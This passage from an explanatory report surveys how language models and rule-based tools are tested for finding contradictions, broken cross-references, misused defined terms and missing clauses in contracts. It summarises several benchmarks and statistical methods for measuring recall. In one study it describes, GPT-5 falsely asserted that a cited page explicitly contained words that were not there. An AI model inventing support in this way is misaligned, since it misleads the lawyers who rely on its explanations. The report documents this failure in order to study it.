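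Human evaluators noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases. Mantravadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the contradictions are subtle, but some may not have been contradictions. The scores also suggest this, because they fit a set with 38 genuine contradictions within documents and 51 between documents, while the paper lists 48 and 56. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but annotators may have rejected some of the planted contradictions.

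Writing the documents from scratch did not prevent unplanned conflicts either. To catch these, the researchers combined the reports of three detectors with the list of planted conflicts, and annotators judged every pair of sentences in the combined set. The best detector, which combined GPT-4o with a smaller entailment model, had 89.5% recall and 89.5% precision for conflicts within documents, and 76.5% recall and 66.1% precision for conflicts between documents. An unplanned conflict that all three detectors missed would not be in the set, so the true recall could be lower.

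### Five faults in a share purchase agreement

Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, tested a different kind of tool. ContractCheck is a program that translates a contract into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for combinations that cannot all be true. The researchers took a template for the sale of a company, about 11,300 words long in German and English together, and planted five faults:

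- The seller owns 100% of the shares in one clause and 90% in another.
- The minimum claim for compensation is €20,000, but total compensation cannot exceed 1% of the €1.8 million price, which is €18,000.
- A clause makes a promise about real estate that the company does not own.
- A further payment can fall due before the seller receives the accounts that it depends on.
- Interest on the price begins after the last date on which the sale can close.

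The second fault is a good one to plant because no two clauses look incompatible. A reader has to calculate 1% of the price to see that the buyer can never receive compensation.

ContractCheck found all five faults, and every problem it reported in this contract came from one of them. It also reported nothing in a short example that Khoja and colleagues had written without faults. But they had translated the contract into the tool's format by hand, and a person doing this may notice or accidentally remove an error. They also designed both the checks and the faults, so the test shows only that the tool can find the kinds of faults it was built to detect. They do not claim that it finds every inconsistency.

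### Planted errors in financial documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built a larger test of 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. The documents include contracts and company bylaws. Finance experts listed mistakes they had seen in real documents, GPT-4o wrote similar ones into the test documents and checked them, and five experts made the final selection by hand.

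The researchers divided the errors into three groups. General errors include impossible dates such as 31 April, financial knowledge errors include misused terms and wrong legal references, and reasoning errors include mismatched figures and conflicting clauses. A model got credit only if it reported both the right sentence and the right type of error, which is a stricter rule than the one for CLAUSE.

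| Group | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o precision | Human recall | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than the human reviewers did, but most of what it reported was wrong. It may have had an advantage because it had written the errors, and the comparison is out of date because He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025. The human scores still provide a useful baseline. A model that misses half of the reasoning errors is doing badly in absolute terms but no worse than these reviewers.

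### How many plants are enough?

A recall score is an estimate from a sample of errors. Suppose a tester plants 40 errors and a model finds 28, which is 70% recall. With different plants of the same difficulty, the model might have found 25 or 31. A 95% interval gives a range that allows for this kind of luck. For a recall of *p* on *n* plants, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

- (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

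If a model finds 28 of 40 planted errors, its measured recall is 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 55% to 82%. A second model that finds 32 of another 40 planted errors, for a recall of 80%, might not be any better.

The same formula gives a range of 57% to 100% for ContractCheck's five out of five. If the best LegalWiz detector found 34 of 38 contradictions within documents, as its scores imply, its range is 76% to 96%. Scores for separate kinds of error are even less certain. If eight of the 40 planted errors are broken cross-references and the model finds four, the range for that kind is about 22% to 78%. A tester needs more than 300 planted errors to measure a recall near 70% to within five percentage points.

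The formula treats each planted error as an independent trial, but several errors planted in one contract, or in several versions of it, give less information than the same number of unrelated errors. The formula also assumes that the planted errors are real errors. CLAUSE has so many planted errors that chance barely affects the estimate, but no number of them can correct for a filter that removed the subtle ones.

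### Estimating the total from two reviewers

A tester can also estimate the number of errors without planting any, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. For a contract, the errors found by two independent reviewers can serve as the two catches.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 real errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If that reviewer also found about half of all the errors, the 15 errors on the second list are half of the total:

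- estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The first reviewer's recall is about 67% and the second's is 50%. These figures are rough because the estimate depends heavily on how many errors both reviewers found. With eight shared errors, the estimated total would be about 38, and with twelve it would be 25.

The calculation assumes that each reviewer is no more likely to find an error the other found than one the other missed. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose the contract has 50 errors, and 20 of them depend on a technical schedule that neither reviewer understands. The reviewers could produce the same two lists as before, and the estimate would still be 30. When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimated total is too low and the estimated recall of both reviewers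 is too high.

This is a particular problem when both reviewers are language models. Two runs of the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors, as the repeated wrong answers on ContractNLI suggest, and different models may have learned from much of the same text. A lawyer and a model would probably make a better pair. Reviewers who specialize can cause the opposite error. If one checks only numbers and the other only definitions, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. Someone also has to remove the false alarms from both lists before the estimate is made.

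### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A recall score on planted errors is useful only if the model would do about as well on errors that drafters make by accident. A study by He and colleagues provides some evidence on this by comparing their altered documents with 50 real ones, in which they counted 187 errors. The real documents averaged 3.7 errors each and the altered ones 4.2. General errors made up 55% of the real errors and 43% of the planted ones, while reasoning errors made up 18% and 27%. The researchers deliberately made the planted errors more evenly spread across types of error.

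The different mix has little effect on the overall score. Weighting GPT-4o's recall in each group by the planted mix gives about 65%, and weighting it by the real mix gives about 68%. This assumes that a real reasoning error is as easy to find as a planted one, which the comparison does not test. The 187 real errors are also only those that somebody found, so kinds that are hard to find may make up a larger share of all real errors than of these 187.

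Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. CLAUSE's filter favored conflicts that a reader would recognize immediately, and the LegalWiz prompts required a direct contradiction of a clear sentence. A model-written sentence may also stand out because of its style in a contract drafted by lawyers. An error in a signed contract, by contrast, has usually survived at least one lawyer's review, and probably several.

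When He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on errors made by the same process as their test errors but without the final human check, its F1 on conflicting expressions rose from 29% to 51%. Its F1 on conflicting clauses rose only from 26% to 29%. Some of the larger gain may come from the model learning how GPT-4o writes errors, which would not help it find a drafter's mistakes.

Planted errors are not always easy to find, though. People noticed fewer than half of the LegalWiz contradictions and fewer than half of the financial reasoning errors. Testers can also imitate how natural errors arise. Drafters often change one copy of a provision and forget the other, so a tester can find a term that appears twice in a real contract and edit only one copy. The wording then remains the original lawyer's, and the only sign of the error is that the two passages disagree.

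A more direct check would be to collect real errors that came to light later, through a correction, an amendment or a lawsuit, and test whether a model finds them in the uncorrected contracts. The collection would be small and would favor errors that cost somebody money. But if a model found 80% of the planted errors and only 40% of the real ones, a tester would know not to rely on the higher figure.

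## Why do models miss broken cross-references and misused defined terms?

Language models miss many broken cross-references and undefined terms, although these should be the easiest defects to find because a reviewer can look each one up. A long contract may contain hundreds of terms and cross-references, and a reviewer has to check all of them.

### What the check involves

A complete check has five steps:

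1. List every definition and the part of the document it covers.
2. List every cross-reference, including those without a number, such as "the preceding clause".
3. Find every use of each defined term, and every capitalised phrase that has no definition.
4. Find the target of each cross-reference.
5. Read the target and decide whether it does what the pointing clause assumes.

A short program can do most of the first four steps. For the sample agreement, let H be the set of clause numbers, P the numbers that the six quoted clauses refer to, D the defined terms and U the capitalised terms in use. If the opening lines define "Supplier" and "Customer", then:

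- H = {1, 2, …, 13} and P = {3, 14.2}
- D = {Supplier, Customer} and U = {Supplier, Customer, Liability Cap}
- broken cross-references = P − H = {14.2}
- undefined terms = U − D = {Liability Cap}

The minus sign removes everything in the second set from the first. The program finds the errors in clauses 9 and 11 without interpreting either clause.

Step 5 is harder. Suppose someone tries to fix clause 9 by changing 14.2 to 13. Clause 13 exists, so the program reports nothing, but that clause is about returning papers and gives nobody a right to terminate. Most readers would notice. Now suppose clause 9 refers instead to clause 8, which explains how to deliver a notice of termination. Both clauses are about termination, but clause 8 doesn't give anyone a right to terminate either. To catch this error, a reviewer has to work out what the referenced clause must provide and see that clause 8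 doesn't provide it.

In a similar example from He et al., a contract defines "basic medical insurance" by reference to China's Regulations on Government Investment, when it should refer to the Social Insurance Law. Both laws exist, so a program that checks only whether the cited law exists would accept the reference.

Real errors of this kind can be very small. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of AI agents that look for false legal citations, lists 17 minor errors in genuine court briefs. The researchers found them while checking agents' reports that had looked like false alarms. One brief cites page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68, and another cites volume 624 of a law report instead of volume 642. A contract drafter whose reference is off by one, like the page number, will point to the adjacent clause, which is often about the same subject.

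### ContractScrub

*ContractScrub*, published by Yejin Bang, Kirsty Fielding and four colleagues in 2026, is the most direct test of this work. Experienced lawyers recorded the defects already in the contracts and inserted more, and the answer list includes both.

According to *Thomson*, the test has 44 contracts and 3,014 items in nine categories, including misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. About half of the items, 1,505, test whether a model can extract the defined terms from the contract, which is part of step 1. These items are not errors.

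The score is macro-average recall, the mean of the recall in each category. Suppose a model extracts 95% of the defined terms and half of the items in each of the other eight categories. It has found about 72% of all items, but its macro-average recall is only 55%.

The two published abstracts report different results. The one for ICML, a machine-learning conference, states that only one model scored above 0.60, while the one dated 20 August 2026 states that only one reached 0.75. Both could be true of the same results if one model scored at least 0.75 and all the others scored 0.60 or less. Or the researchers may have added newer models or changed the scoring. Neither abstract explains the difference or reports precision.

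Four of the six authors also worked on Thomson, the legal model Thomson Reuters is developing, and the company benefits if general-purpose models look weak at legal work. However, Thomson didn't score well on the test. Its large version scored 56.3%, and 58.7% when it wrote three answers and merged them into one.

### Stopping before the end of the list

A model may miss an error because it stops before reaching it. If the 1,509 items that are not term extraction are all errors, ContractScrub has about 34 errors per contract, compared with about 1.2 reported issues per signed contract in Spellbook's study. A model that described the ten most serious errors in a ContractScrub contract and then stopped would find fewer than a third of them, even if it understood every clause it read, and a lawyer reading its report could not tell that it had stopped early.

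Another of *Thomson*'s results fits this explanation. One part of FaithEval, a test of how closely a model keeps to the documents it receives, uses documents that contradict each other about the question asked. The model should point out the contradiction rather than choose one side. The large version of Thomson scored 99.1%. The question shows what to look for, whereas a model checking a contract has to decide which terms and cross-references to compare. The tests also differ in other ways, so incomplete lists may not explain the whole gap between 99% and 56%.

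Repeating the review and merging the three answers added only 2.4 percentage points. All three answers may have missed the same items, and the merging step may also have discarded some correct findings. In a set of open-ended tasks, the Thomson researchers found that the best answer in a batch kept improving as the batch grew, but that merging captured only about 40% of the possible gain.

### Right topic, wrong page

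A model can also accept a bad match when both the pointer and its target are in its input. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this by altering real citations from court opinions and legal briefs in three ways. The easiest version replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. A harder one, used only for the opinions, substituted another case cited in the same document. The hardest kept the right case and changed only the pinpoint, the page number that US legal citations often include to show exactly where the support is.

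Each model read a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the cited page, or the full case if the citation didn't specify a page. It then judged whether the source supported the statement. Because the model didn't have to list the citations or find their sources, its mistakes come mostly from comparing the statement and the source poorly.

The table shows the court-opinion results for five of the 14 model configurations. The last column is the share of correct citations that the model rejected.

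| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 48.5% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

The 14 configurations had wrong-page scores of 36.5% to 60.6% on opinions and did better on briefs, scoring 51.5% to 82.7%. GPT-4o had the highest score on opinions partly because it rejected many citations, including about a third of the correct ones.

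In one example, a court opinion cites a securities case about a casino for the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context". The correct page is 364, but the altered citation gives page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly stated the rule. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it wrote that the page expressly contained words that weren't there, and a lawyer who read only its explanation would probably believe it.

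Most of the hardest examples included a quotation. In 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors. The search would also have flagged harmless differences, such as a missing "of" or a pair of square brackets.

Verma then changed the prompt to tell the models to check quotations and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. On court opinions, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but they also rejected more correct citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more suspicious of everything. That description fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because its catch rate for wrong pages rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its rejections of correct citations rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

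Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable, because a rule can appear on more than one page of a decision. A model that accepts a citation to the second page is right, but the test counts it as wrong. Three legal analysts who judged a sample of 23 citations from the opinions agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time on average. Newer models have replaced several of those tested.

It's hard to know how closely these figures apply to contracts. A clause is usually shorter than a page of a court decision, so it should be easier to compare. But a clause that says "under clause 8" rarely quotes clause 8, so there are no exact words to search for.

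### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Similarly, a model that reads a clause without its definitions may give a defined term its everyday meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor had to report the use of a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

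Wu and Xiao also made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote multiple-choice questions about the terms. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were invented words, and some kept their usual meanings. When it wasn't given the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meanings.

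A reviewer can easily overlook a missing definition when the term is a common word, whereas an invented word at least makes the gap noticeable. Capital letters give some warning in a contract, but the model misread "Trademarks" even though it was capitalized.

Recent models usually follow a definition once it is in the prompt. On a separate set of 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra applied that meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%.

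Asking a model to write its own definition did not help. On 761 of the questions about made-up vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 70% of the time without a definition and 97% of the time with the original one. When it first wrote its own explanation of the term, without seeing the source, it was right 71% of the time. It corrected 86 answers it had got wrong without a definition, but got 79 wrong that it had previously got right.

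Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Wu and Xiao gave GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions about contracts from CUAD, 300 at each of five difficulty levels. Adding the definition raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 wrong answers but made 83 right answers wrong. One possible reason is that a definition may depend on other parts of the contract. In one case, the answer was in a redacted exhibit.

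Another possible reason is that some official answers are wrong. A model wrote most of the questions and answers. When two other models checked 20 of the contract answers against the source, both agreed with only 13. An author also reviewed 27 questions from across the study, most of them disputed, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. The comparison between kinds of word is stronger evidence, because the checking models agreed with 18 of the 20 official answers they checked for the made-up vocabularies.

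Standard tests may not reveal this problem. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to ContractNLI, accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, so a lawyer can infer little from a good score on that test about how a model handles defined terms.

### Definitions in another part of the document

A definition can be on page 2 and the clause that uses it on page 60. Some systems handle long contracts by searching for relevant passages and showing the model only those. When Wu and Xiao tried this on CUAD contracts, the search retrieved the definition needed for a question only 29% to 44% of the time. In the other cases, the model could not have applied the definition because it was never given it.

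If the whole document fits, giving it to the model avoids that problem. But the model still has to connect passages that are far apart, which Koreeda and Manning's 2021 model had trouble doing. *Thomson* includes more recent results from general tests, with texts that run to well over 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Ten large models scored between 53% and 76%. But the tasks include arithmetic and questions about computer code, so a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to distance. A better test for contracts would move a definition from one page to another, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the model's answers changed.

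Distance is a particular problem when one reference leads to another. Suppose a contract defines "Confidential Information" as the information listed in Schedule 2, and Schedule 2 lists "all Confidential Information". Both references point to text that exists, but a reader who follows them goes in a circle and never learns what the term means. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), which describes a system for checking Greek legislation, predicts that its model will tend to miss circular references that span two documents, because the chain is longer than the text the model can read at once. The researchers had not yet measured how often this happens.

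### What ordinary software does better

A conventional program can do some of these checks more reliably than a language model because it applies the same test to every item in a list, whether the item is on page 2 or page 60.

| Job | Ordinary program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Find pointers to clauses that don't exist | Reliable if the numbering is regular | May skip some |
| Find capitalised terms without a definition | Good, but also reports names and headings | May skip some, but can recognise a name |
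| Find definitions that the document never uses | Good | Has to search the whole document |
| Find circular references | Good if it has every document | May lose the chain |
| Decide whether "services" should have been "Services" | Can only list the places | Can judge from context |
| Decide whether a clause names the wrong party | Cannot usually tell | Can judge from context |
| Decide whether an existing target is the right one | Can compare numbers and headings | Can judge from context, with many errors |

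These programs may mistake a reference to section 5 of an Act for a reference to clause 5 of the contract, or misread "clauses 3 to 7 inclusive". Drafters can make checking easier by writing the heading after the number, as in "clause 3 (Payment)". If someone later inserts a new clause and the payment terms become clause 4, the program can detect that the number and the heading no longer match. Similarly, a legal citation usually gives the name of the case as well as its volume and page, which is why, as Verma notes, a database lookup can catch most citations to cases that don't exist.

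It would be sensible to have a program compile the lists and find the targets, and have a model judge the matches one at a time. For each pointer, the program would give the model the clause containing it, the full text of the target and the definitions of any terms in either. The model would first state what the clause needs from the target, then quote the words that provide it. The program could check that the target contains the quoted words, which would expose invented support of the kind GPT-5 gave for the casino page.

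This would largely deal with skipped items and distant definitions, but it would help less with mistaken judgments, because a model can quote real words from the target that don't support the clause that refers to it. In Verma's test, models considered only one citation at a time and, with the original prompt, still accepted between 39% and 64% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

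## Is a missing provision harder to find than a contradiction?

A reviewer can show a contradiction by quoting two passages. In the sample agreement, anyone can then compare the two payment periods in clauses 3 and 7 and look for something that reconciles them. A missing provision can't be quoted, so a reviewer who reports that the agreement doesn't say how long it lasts needs a reason to expect that it would. The reviewer also has to read all 13 clauses, because any of them could contain a sentence such as "this agreement lasts two years".

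*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a paper about lists of acceptable answers that language models write, makes the same point formally. A reviewer who can always tell whether an item belongs on the list, but only after naming it, can go through the entries and remove every wrong one. To find a missing entry, however, the reviewer has to think of it first, and a limited number of guesses can never prove that nothing is missing. The argument applies to people as well as to models. Reviewers may still notice omissions, but they may also suggest items that don't belong. One large model in the study suggested more than five wrong additions per test item.

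A model that looks for missing provisions can report that a clause is absent when it is present (a false alarm), or fail to notice that a clause is absent. A model that rarely makes one of these errors may often make the other.

### Three standards for what should be there

The reason to expect a provision can come from the document itself, from an outside list or from similar documents.

| Standard | What it can find | What it cannot find |
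|---|---|---|
| The document's own promises | The sample agreement's missing term, because clause 13 depends on "expiry" | Anything that no other clause relies on, such as a choice of governing law |
| A checklist or a statute | Any listed item, even if nothing in the document hints at it | Items that only this deal needs |
| Comparable documents | Provisions that most agreements of the same kind contain | Unusual provisions, and gaps that the other documents share |

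A reference to something the document never provides is the strongest evidence of a defect, because it shows that the parties were relying on the missing item. The unstated default interest rate in Spellbook's study is a clear example.

CUAD's 41 categories can serve as a checklist. They include the expiration date, so a reviewer using the list would find the gap in the sample agreement even without noticing the word "expiry" in clause 13. But most checklist items missing from a contract are not defects. About 70% of the questions in CUAD's test set have no clause to find, and only one of the set's 102 contracts requires a party to deposit source code with a third party. Statutes that require particular provisions are a firmer standard because omitting one breaks the law, but they cover only those provisions.

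Comparing similar documents can reveal gaps that aren't on any checklist. If 19 of a company's 20 supply contracts limit liability, it is worth asking why the twentieth doesn't, though the parties may have left the limit out on purpose. Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* describes three reasons for silence in a contract. The parties may have disagreed and left the point open, they may have decided the term was not worth writing, perhaps because the law's default suited them, or they may not have thought of the problem. Only the last is an oversight, and the text alone often doesn't show which reason applies.

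### Reporting that a clause is absent when it is there

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used CUAD's checklist to test four proprietary models and 15 open-source ones, counting versions of the same model separately. Each model received a whole contract and a question about one category, such as the date the initial term expires. It had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause".

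The table's middle column shows how often a model gave that answer when the contract did contain a clause. Liu and colleagues call this a share of all test cases, but only about 30% of the questions have a clause to find, so a rate of 30.6% makes sense only as a share of those questions.

The last column shows the opposite error, quoting something when there was nothing to find. Liu and colleagues do not report this rate, but it follows approximately from their other scores. They give both F1 and F2, a similar measure that puts more weight on recall:

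- F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Assuming that Liu and colleagues pooled all the questions, the two scores together give precision and recall, which give the number of false quotations.

| Model | Reported no clause when there was one | Quoted text when there was no clause (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | about 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | about 49% |
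| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | about 32% |
| GPT 4.1 | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 11.0% | about 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | about 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | about 6% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 30.6% | about 6% |

Apart from Llama, these models make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Liu and colleagues call Gemma 3 4B's zero rate of false absences (reporting a clause as missing when it is present) impressive, but the model achieved it by quoting something in answer to almost every question, and its F1 was only 0.188. The proprietary models also rarely reported a false absence, but they often reported a clause that wasn't there.

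The 7.1% false alarm rate is a bigger problem when few contracts lack the clause. On this test, about 96% of GPT 4.1's "no related clause" answers were right, mainly because most of the clauses really were absent. Lawyers are more interested in clauses that nearly every contract should have. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 contracts lack such a clause. At the rates in the table, GPT 4.1 would report 40 of those gaps but also about 67 that don't exist, so only 37% of its reports would be right.

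The true figure would vary by clause. GPT 4.1 mini had an F1 of about 0.9 on governing law and close to zero on some rarer categories, such as uncapped liability. Standard clauses are easier to find, so they should cause fewer false alarms than the average suggests. The models date from mid-2025, and their successors may do better on both kinds of error.

### Finding a clause that is not there

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) directly measures false quotations by an older program, a version of the RoBERTa language model trained on CUAD. "Abstention" means returning nothing when there is nothing to find. The program scores each passage and returns those above a cutoff. Tekin, an independent researcher, set the cutoffs to find 90% of the relevant passages in a separate set of contracts. On the 102 test contracts, the program found 82%.

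The trade-off was a lot of irrelevant text. The test set has 2,938 questions with no clause to find, and the program returned text for 1,335 of them (45.4%). These questions produced almost two-thirds of everything it returned. In six categories, it returned text for every contract that had no relevant clause.

Each of these answers can hide a missing provision. A lawyer who reads the quoted passage may see that it is irrelevant and conclude that the clause is missing, but software that records only whether the program found something will mark the clause as present.

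The program had the opposite problem with source code deposits. It returned nothing for that category in any test contract, because the contracts Tekin used to set the cutoffs contained no examples of it. It made no false quotations, but it missed all five passages in the one contract that had them.

Tekin tested one old program with cutoffs that favored recall, so the 45.4% is not an estimate for current language models. The program may also have trained on the contracts that Tekin used to set the cutoffs.

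### Do models notice when someone removes text?

Each question in CUAD names one clause to look for. A reviewer without a checklist has to notice first that a provision is missing, and tests outside contract law suggest that this is difficult for models.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. An ordinary program can solve this by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 69.6%.

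Three models also attempted the reverse task, which was to find lines inserted from the Harry Potter books instead of lines that had been deleted. Their F1 scores for inserted lines were about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. For deleted lines, they scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. When they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look. Drafters create a similar marker when they leave a bracketed blank to fill in later.

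Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for contract review, where a single clause may be missing.

Newer scores are mixed. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a standard format for describing machine-learning tests, reports a repeat of AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 23% or 45% on code, depending on which of two procedures the researchers used to recreate the test. The difference between the two code scores suggests that the test's setup affects results on that task. In June 2026, the 2025 models still led the project's own leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*.

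Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model is useful for contract review. A reviewer who has the earlier draft can find deletions with ordinary comparison software, and a reviewer who doesn't have it is doing a different task from the one tested.

### Missing facts in medical notes

A medical test comes closer, because the model has to compare meaning instead of matching lines. Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the patient's note, and a second model may then check the note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one flawed copy. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202, so that it conflicted with the transcript or had no support in it.

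They tried eight ways of asking a GPT model to check the notes. For each pair, they recorded whether the model scored the flawed note lower than the correct one, counting a tie as half right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The eight methods were right 79% to 94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts were missing.

In some pairs, a fact appeared twice in the note and the researchers deleted only one mention, so an alert reader might reasonably see no gap. But even when the researchers removed every mention of the fact, the best method was right only 69% of the time.

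In practice, a checker sees one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The best scoring method flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, which is little better than flagging notes at random. Asking the model a yes/no question about whether the note was complete made it flag more notes of both kinds.

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task so that models listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, but the model could also reason before answering, which may account for part of the gain. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions.

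The eight original methods all used the same model, with reasoning turned off. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the correct ones, so the choice of model matters too. It was still worse at detecting missing facts than wrong ones.

A contract has no transcript, but a term sheet, the short summary of a deal that parties often agree on before lawyers draft the contract, could serve the same purpose. A model could list each agreed point and look for the clause that implements it. This would find points that the drafter forgot, unless the term sheet also omits them.

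### Guessing a missing term correctly

Arbel and Hoffman tested whether a reader can work out what a missing clause said. They took three real contracts from court files, hid one negotiated clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would settle. In one dispute, an agency had booked a rapper for a concert, which he cancelled because of an injury. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the concert didn't take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the reason. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers about who owed what.

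| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | about 59% |
| Six language models | 88.3% |

The models also got 87% right on 119 more contracts, almost all filed in 2025 or 2026. Most were filed too recently to be in the training data of the two models with known cutoff dates.

Much of this success came from relying on what such contracts usually contain. On the original three, the models were right 68% of the time even when they were given only the contract's title and the dispute. On the 119, they were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, and 59.8% when it departed from that rule. These last two percentages are approximate because a model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual. All six models missed a clause that let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without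 the owner's consent.

Every reader in the experiment saw a label where the clause had been, so it did not test whether anyone would notice the gap. But the results suggest that a model may miss a gap because it can easily predict the usual term. It may read the contract as if the term were there and answer questions on that basis, without ever reporting that the term is missing. This is an inference from the results, not something Arbel and Hoffman found. The model that gave "Trademarks" its everyday meaning when the definition was missing behaved similarly, though nobody had asked it to look for gaps.

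The opposite inference is also plausible, because a model that knows what a loan agreement usually contains has a good standard for noticing what a particular one lacks. To find out which is right, a tester could delete the same clauses without leaving a label, renumber the contract and ask the models what is missing. If a model could supply a clause nine times in ten but reported its absence only three times in ten, its tendency to fill the gap would be keeping it from noticing that the clause is missing.

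### How much harder is it in a contract?

The medical test is the strongest evidence that models find a missing statement harder to detect than a wrong one, and AbsenceBench, which tested older models, also suggests this. The difference looks smaller on contracts. In the CLAUSE results for conflicts within CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed planted omissions only slightly more often than planted inconsistencies. This is probably because each of those omissions came with another passage that conflicted with it, so the model had conflicting text to find, as it does with "expiry" in clause 13.

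People may not share the models' difficulty. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or wrong statements. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

A missing provision is therefore probably harder for a model to find than a contradiction when no other clause depends on it and the model has only a general instruction to look for problems. A list of expected provisions removes much of that disadvantage, but the model must still judge correctly whether each one is there. In ContractEval, GPT 4.1 quoted an irrelevant passage for about one in five of the absent clauses.

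## How can a system find the conflicting pair among hundreds of clauses?

Before a model can compare two clauses, the system has to select them as a pair. In a long contract, finding that pair is a search problem that most contract-review products do not address.

### What contract-review products look for

Many products compare a contract with a company's checklist. Suppose a company requires every supplier to give it at least 45 days to pay. A product checking the sample agreement could find clause 7 and report that the contract meets the requirement, without reporting the 30 days in clause 3.

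Other products answer questions about a contract, such as a tool from the legal AI company Harvey that fills in a table of answers for each document. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) reports the company's own comparison of the tool with lawyers, using 22 to 37 questions for each type of contract. Lawyers working with the tool scored at least 5% higher than the lawyers or the tool alone. Some questions require connecting several clauses, so the tool might come across a contradiction, but de la Roche describes no test of whether it would report one.

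The tools that look for internal defects are proofreading tools. Spellbook's Proofread searches for undefined terms and broken cross-references. The review tool that Spellbook ran on filed contracts also reported contradictions.

*The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), by LegalOn, compared the company's own checklist product with general-purpose models in 3,282 pairs of reviews. LegalOn's product checked each of about 21 checklist items separately, while the other models received the whole contract and the whole list in one prompt. Another language model judged which review was better and ranked LegalOn's product first on every type of provision.

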